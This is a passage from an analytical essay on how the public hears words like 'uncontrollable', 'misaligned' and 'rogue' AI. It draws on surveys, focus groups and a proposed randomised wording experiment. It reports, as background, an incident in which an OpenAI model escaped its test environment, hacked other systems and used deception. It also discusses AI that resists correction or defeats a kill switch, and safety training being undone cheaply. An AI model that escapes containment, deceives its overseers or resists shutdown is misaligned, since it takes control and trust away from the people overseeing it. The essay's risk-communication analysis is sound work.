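Researchers could settle much of this by testing three versions of one article, identical except that the first calls the AI "uncontrollable", the second "misaligned" and the third "rogue". They would assign readers to the versions at random, so that differences in politics or education would even out across the groups. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) compared whole themes, using 1,063 respondents, so it couldn't isolate the effect of a single word.

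The survey should measure concern and support for regulation, but it should also test what readers understood. It could ask them to explain in their own words why the AI would be dangerous and to say whether people could switch it off. Someone who doesn't know which version each reader saw would score the answers. Without this test, a word that frightened readers but left them imagining an ordinary malfunction would look like a success.

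To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% of readers, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.50 \times 0.50)}{(0.50 - 0.40)^2} \approx 385$$

readers per version, or 1,155 for all three. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. This is affordable, since the Oxford master's experiment in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* had 1,200 participants. Groups of 50 could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 points, such as 40% against 67%. If the researchers wanted to compare every pair of words and correct for making three comparisons, they would need a little over 500 readers per version.

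The three words are not synonyms, so the researchers would have to write an article about an AI that all three describe. They should also use the word being tested more often than the TIME article does, because changing two words in a thousand might have too small an effect to detect. To detect a difference of 5 points instead of 10, they would need about 1,530 readers for each version.

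## What audiences hear, and what critics would say instead

Nobody seems to have tested the word "uncontrollable" on its own, so its critics rely on conversations with voters, focus groups and surveys of broader messages. They object that people misunderstand or disbelieve talk of losing control, and that such talk doesn't move people to act and distracts them from the harm AI already does. Only the objection about misunderstanding concerns control language itself. The others concern stories about a rogue superintelligence or warnings of extinction, so they apply to "uncontrollable AI" only when a writer uses the phrase to tell such a story or give such a warning.

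### Who loses control, and of what

"Loss of control" can mean at least three things to a reader. An AI may resist when people try to stop or correct it, which is the meaning in the TIME headline. People may willingly hand decisions over to AI until they have little say left. Or ordinary people may have no say over the companies and governments that own AI, even if the AI obeys its owners perfectly.

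In spring 2026, a volunteer with about 160 hours of canvassing experience was canvassing in New York for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who favours AI safety laws. The volunteer reported on a forum that voters had recently become surprisingly open to the subject, and that about nine in ten stayed for the full conversation when told that humanity could lose control of AI.

A commenter doubted that the voters had understood. The commenter argued that most hostility to AI is about how companies, governments and employers use it, and that voters take "loss of control" to mean their own lack of control over these institutions. The commenter compared the canvasser to a UFO enthusiast who hears astronomers complain about "the UFO problem" and concludes that they believe in alien spaceships. In another commenter's experience, ordinary people do ask whether AI will take over the world, though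 they take the threat to their jobs more seriously.

These are anecdotes, but the focus groups in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* support the doubter. Some participants were well-educated people who use AI a lot and worry about it. They connected AI with a wider loss of control, but their examples were the exploitation of cheap labour and rich "tech bros" who see only money.

The canvasser replied that political allies can have different reasons as long as they want the same measures. That is reasonable for a measure such as safety testing. But the canvasser admitted that a demand to halt AI development would split the alliance, because a halt might now cause a recession and put people out of work. The misunderstanding also matters if voters would be content with a remedy that doesn't address the danger. Public ownership of AI companies might satisfy someone who resents their power, but it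 would not make an AI that resists correction any safer.

In November 2026, a public dispute broke out over whether people should willingly hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view argue that just as people should drive less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it would be irrational to refuse AI control once it can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

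Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Mills quotes one of these, in which he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

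Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of talking about "human control and agency" for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products as everyone else. Whether or not that is fair, everyone in the dispute says they favour human control. Saying so commits them to little, as does agreeing with von Wendt that nobody should build an uncontrollable AI.

They also weren't mainly arguing about an AI that resists correction. By von Wendt's definition, an AI that runs a hospital because people asked it to is not uncontrollable as long as people can take the job back, though delegation might make that difficult. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. People who no longer understand a system may be unable to correct it, even if it never resists.

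Specialists also use "loss of control" to describe people delegating decisions to AI. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) gives that name to two arguments. In one, AI becomes so much better than people at making decisions that they leave most decisions to it, like a child king with more competent advisers. In the other, AI speeds events up until people have no time to make meaningful choices. Neither argument requires AI to resist correction. The paper uses a different name, "competent non-aligned agents", for the argument most like the one in the TIME article, which is about capable AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare.

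A reader who takes "uncontrollable AI" to mean delegation has not misread the experts, and writers who mean something else have to make that clear. They can do this by naming who loses control and of what. For example, readers are unlikely to mistake "The engineers who built it might be unable to switch it off" for a complaint about billionaires.

### Whether people believe it

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and so wrongly dismiss existential risk from AI altogether. He thinks the deeper danger is the power that superintelligence would give its users. In his main example, a doomsday cult asks an AI to help it make and release a deadly virus. Developers can train an AI to refuse, but other people can undo that training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that further training costing a few hundred dollars made an openly available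 model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. If a cheap technology capable of ending humanity is possible, superintelligence might discover it centuries before people would.

The AI in Nielsen's example does exactly what its user asks, which is a serious objection to "uncontrollable". People who hear that the danger is uncontrollable AI may conclude that controllable AI is safe. "Misaligned" has a similar problem, at least if it means only that the AI fails to do what its user intends. Nielsen also thinks that much alignment work speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities without protecting the world from the technologies that AI could help people build.

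His claim about what people find implausible is less well supported. The sceptics he quotes are prominent technologists such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, and the public may doubt different things. Grace and Young tested their arguments on ordinary Americans, and AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the results. Survey participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, both before and after reading one argument.

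The arguments that raised estimates most were about human affairs getting out of hand. One was that AI will help people create dangerous technologies, which is close to Nielsen's own argument, and another was loss of control through speed. The arguments about competent non-aligned agents and loss of control through delegation raised them less. Since only one of the two control arguments did better than the misalignment argument, there is no reason to think that the word "control" made the difference.

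The results are also very noisy. The main round split 500 participants among eleven arguments, or about 45 people per argument if the groups were equal. In an average group of that size, nine people raised their estimate, seven lowered it and the rest kept it the same. One of the eleven arguments was a placebo, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top for how compelling participants found it. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* couldn't tell what "substantially disempowered" meant, and some participants may have had the same trouble.

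The argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter suggested that it reassured many participants, because it mentioned that experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, while participants had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. A writer who quotes the 5% median from surveys of AI researchers could have the same effect.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that expert warnings in a July 2026 script also failed to convince conservatives, though liberals found them fairly convincing. The warnings came from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of the message. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

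For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and used deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that the July groups had treated as conjecture seemed plausible to the August groups.

The new script also acknowledged that the subject sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Focus groups are also too small to show how common a reaction is. Still, Engagious credits the incident with most of the change, which suggests that disbelief depends partly on whether a writer can cite a real event.

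The August participants mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films, yet they took the danger more seriously than the July groups had. The association with science fiction that worried von Wendt may do less harm if the writer admits the resemblance and then describes a real case. But the case has to support the claim, and the Hugging Face incident shows only that an AI can get out of an enclosure its developers built for it, not that it can defeat most attempts to stop it.

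### Whether it moves people to act

People may believe a warning and do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 messages on 1,063 American respondents in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each question, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones that made them most and least want to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

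Loss of control was not one of the six themes, so the test doesn't show how a message about control would have compared with one about extinction. The test also measured only relative appeal. Existential risk could motivate many people to act and still rank last if jobs and children motivate them more. Each theme was represented by only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower a theme's score, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health.

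A second test also supports the finding about extinction. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14.

A survey for Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research and tools on reasoning, is more informative about control. Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes how 403 Americans rated 16 worries about AI in October 2025, on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Several of the worries correspond to the different meanings of "loss of control":

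| Meaning of "loss of control" | Closest worry in the survey | Rank of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people have no say over those who own AI | AI used for authoritarian control | 3rd |
| Ordinary people have no say over those who own AI | Concentration of power | 5th |
| People hand decisions over | Ceding more and more control to AI | 7th |
| AI resists correction | Superintelligence | 13th |

People seem to worry most about the meaning of "uncontrollable AI" that is furthest from the one in Barten and Yampolskiy's headline. The gap between 3rd place and the lower ranks is hard to explain by chance, but the middle averages are close, so the items ranked 7th and 13th may not really differ. The survey also doesn't show that "control" is a better word than "superintelligence", because the two items described different events. Even the superintelligence item averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned").

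Half of the participants also read a longer description of each worry, with examples. This raised concern by only 0.14 points on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The Engagious result may differ because Engagious told people about an event, while the longer description of superintelligence was hypothetical. A longer explanation of how an AI might escape control may therefore raise concern less than one good real example.

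Reports about the trend in concern contradict each other. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* puts concern about loss of control at a steady 60% or so, citing a 2023 British government survey and a 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of its authors work. A 2026 forum post credits Seismic with finding that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Seismic did its fieldwork in five countries in June 2025, so the 67% presumably comes from an earlier survey, which may have used a different question or covered other countries. The 60% and the 36% probably come from different questions too. Neither claim is clearly based on asking similar people the same question twice, so a writer shouldn't quote either as a trend. American surveys since then, including the Observatory's, suggest that concern has risen.

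*From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends that campaigners start with jobs and children and then press for general measures, such as independent audits and safety testing before release, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise suggests that everyday worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could lead people to worry about loss of control. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* admits that lawmakers might stop at something narrow, such as age limits for chatbots.

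A message can cover both present and future risks. The one that worked for Engagious began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussed the Hugging Face incident, and then turned to future catastrophes, first misuse by people and then AI that threatens humanity by itself. It ended with specific regulations, which conservatives preferred to "more regulation" in general.

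In July, participants supported the proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only support for those policies may not need to talk about uncontrollable AI. But one policy was a "kill switch" to turn AI off in a crisis, and an AI that is uncontrollable in von Wendt's sense might be able to stop anyone from using it. Voters who have never heard of that possibility may think the switch solves the problem.

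### Whether it distracts from present harms

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object to making extinction by a rogue superintelligence a global priority. They were responding to a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws and researchers have limited time and money, so attention to a hypothetical superintelligence would leave less for the problems of surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions. Some rules might also do harm. Restricting the open release of AI models could help contain a dangerous system, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

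Richards and colleagues object to the extinction warning itself, however it is worded, though part of their argument concerns control. They point out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres. Before AI could do without people, they would have to automate everything from mining to chip-making, and they could intervene at each step. This is a good reply to a story in which an AI takes over overnight, but a weaker one to von Wendt's dominance game, where the AI can act through people. Richards and colleagues answer that society should work on the manipulation and scams that AI already makes possible.

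The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of one but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they saw, participants worried more about problems such as bias and job losses than about a future catastrophe.

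The survey experiments are strong evidence against the objection that frightening people about the future makes them complacent about the present. They mostly do not address whether such warnings divert lawmakers' and funders' time and money from present problems. Even if the public can worry about both, a parliament still has to decide which bill to debate first, and the experiments did not measure how lawmakers or funders set priorities.

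The conflict is smaller when the example of lost control is also a present harm. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and hacks another organisation has already harmed someone. One of the policies Engagious tested would make companies report such incidents, and it would be useful even if no AI ever became uncontrollable.
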